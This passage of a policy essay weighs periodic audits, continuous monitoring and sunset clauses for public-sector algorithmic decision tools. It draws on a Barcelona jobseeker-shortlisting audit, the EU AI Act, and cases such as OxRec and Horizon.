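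For decisions about liberty, the wide reading seems better. A score that is too high does a suspect the same harm whether a neural network or a short sum produced it, and OxRec's worst error could have occurred in any program with two formulas. But even the wide reading would leave out software such as Horizon, which followed accounting rules written by people.

### Are reviews at intervals enough?

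The Act requires monitoring throughout a system's life, but a provider must repeat the full compliance check only after a substantial modification. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) argues that even regular audits are not enough, because they examine a system only at certain moments. Eticas, where she works, audited VioGén from outside, but had the public body's cooperation for this paper.

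Her August 2026 audit covers Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. An analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, searches for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the results. The data consist of about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

At each stage where the data allowed, Galdón-Clavell divided each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. She treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, following a benchmark from American employment guidelines. She also compared men and women within salary bands, contract types and age groups, and tracked shortlisting year by year.

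For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. An audit of hiring alone would have missed this gap, because women made up 49.8% of those hired overall, close to their 51.5% share of registered candidates.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the share of candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to about 9%. If the rates for men and women had both halved, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 points, so the general decline could account for more than half of the narrowing. The remaining narrowing occurred because the two rates also became closer in relative terms. Galdón-Clavell cannot tell whether the agency treated women more fairly or the mix of candidates changed.

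The data also omit qualifications and work experience, so some differences in shortlisting may reflect differences between candidates. The paper reports that 24% of records lack gender, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would make up nearly the whole dataset. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same records.

#### Annual figures and continuous monitoring

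An audit would have found a large gap in 2017 and a small one in 2022, although the agency recorded no retraining or deliberate intervention in between. This is good evidence against testing a tool only once, but weaker evidence against regular reviews. The trend consists of one figure per year, so an annual review would have found it too.

Continuous monitoring would reveal sooner whether an update had changed how TalentClue ranks candidates, but it could miss a group that was absent from the start. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but do not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Either way, a chart of shortlisting rates by age would omit them and show nothing unusual.

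Access to data is another problem. The Act makes the provider responsible for the monitoring plan, but the agency holds the shortlisting records and does not know how TalentClue ranks people. Galdón-Clavell recommends making access to such information a condition of purchase. She also wants outside evaluators to support continuous monitoring. Her own organisation could sell that service, but the provider and the agency would need to share data whoever did the work.

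A legal duty to review systems periodically can also fail because few organisations comply. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of 391 employers had published an audit, and 96% of those audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have been less willing to publish them.

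### The case for an expiry date

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, suggests a sunset clause for public-sector AI that takes decisions about people. After about three years, the public body would evaluate whether the system had achieved what it hoped for, and would consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great. The clause would force a decision from an agency that might otherwise collect figures for years without making one. Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggests that organisations consider publishing yearly monitoring reports.

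This is milder than a clause that ends the tool's authorisation automatically, because a body could consider abolition and then do nothing. Both kinds of clause trigger a review even if nobody has changed the design, complained or noticed drift. The agency also knows the date in advance, so it can prepare another way of working, which took the Dutch service seven months.

Three years is reasonable for OxRec, which predicts up to two years ahead. By 2021 the service could have checked the first year's scores against actual reoffending. If it had also compared the program with the published formula, it could have corrected the errors about four years earlier. The American prison score, PATTERN, covers the three years after release, so a three-year deadline would arrive before many results were available. The deadline should allow time for outcomes to become known, but the software should be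 checked earlier.

#### Cost

Evaluations take money and skilled staff. Deloitte charged A$440,000 to review the Australian jobseeker software and later refunded part of the fee. An agency that evaluated each of its 30 tools every three years would need ten evaluations a year, which would cost A$4.4 million at the original price. Most tools would be simpler and cheaper to review, but a small town could still struggle to pay, and it might have too few cases for a meaningful test.

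Agencies that use the same tool could share an evaluation, but each would still have to check its own software and local cases. Governments could also limit sunset clauses to tools that affect liberty, income or safety. Any cost comparison should also count the cost of not checking, which for Horizon includes more than £1.4 billion in compensation.

Letting a tool's authorisation expire can do harm. If VioGén's lapsed because an evaluation was late, police would still need a way to decide which women to protect. An expiry clause for such a tool should require a tested fallback, and perhaps allow one short extension. Without a fallback, officials would have little choice but to renew the authorisation, whatever the evaluation's results.

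#### Renewal by habit

By the time an evaluation is due, staff may have organised their work around the tool, and managers may not want to admit it was a mistake. The agency could then commission a favourable report and renew the tool every three years. The Post Office commissioned several reviews of Horizon and kept defending the system, so regular reviews under its control might have changed little.

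Some conditions would make automatic renewal less likely. Before launch, the agency could publish the required results, such as a maximum calibration error, so that it could not lower the standard later. Someone outside the agency could do the evaluation, and a different body could decide on renewal. The evaluator would also need a sample of cases in which officials had recorded their own judgement before seeing the score.

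The AI Act already uses expiry dates in a limited way. When an outside body certifies a system for one of the listed high-risk uses, the certificate lasts at most four years, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. But the Omnibus confirms that, among those uses, outside certification currently applies only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A provider's own approval of a reoffending score has no such expiry date.
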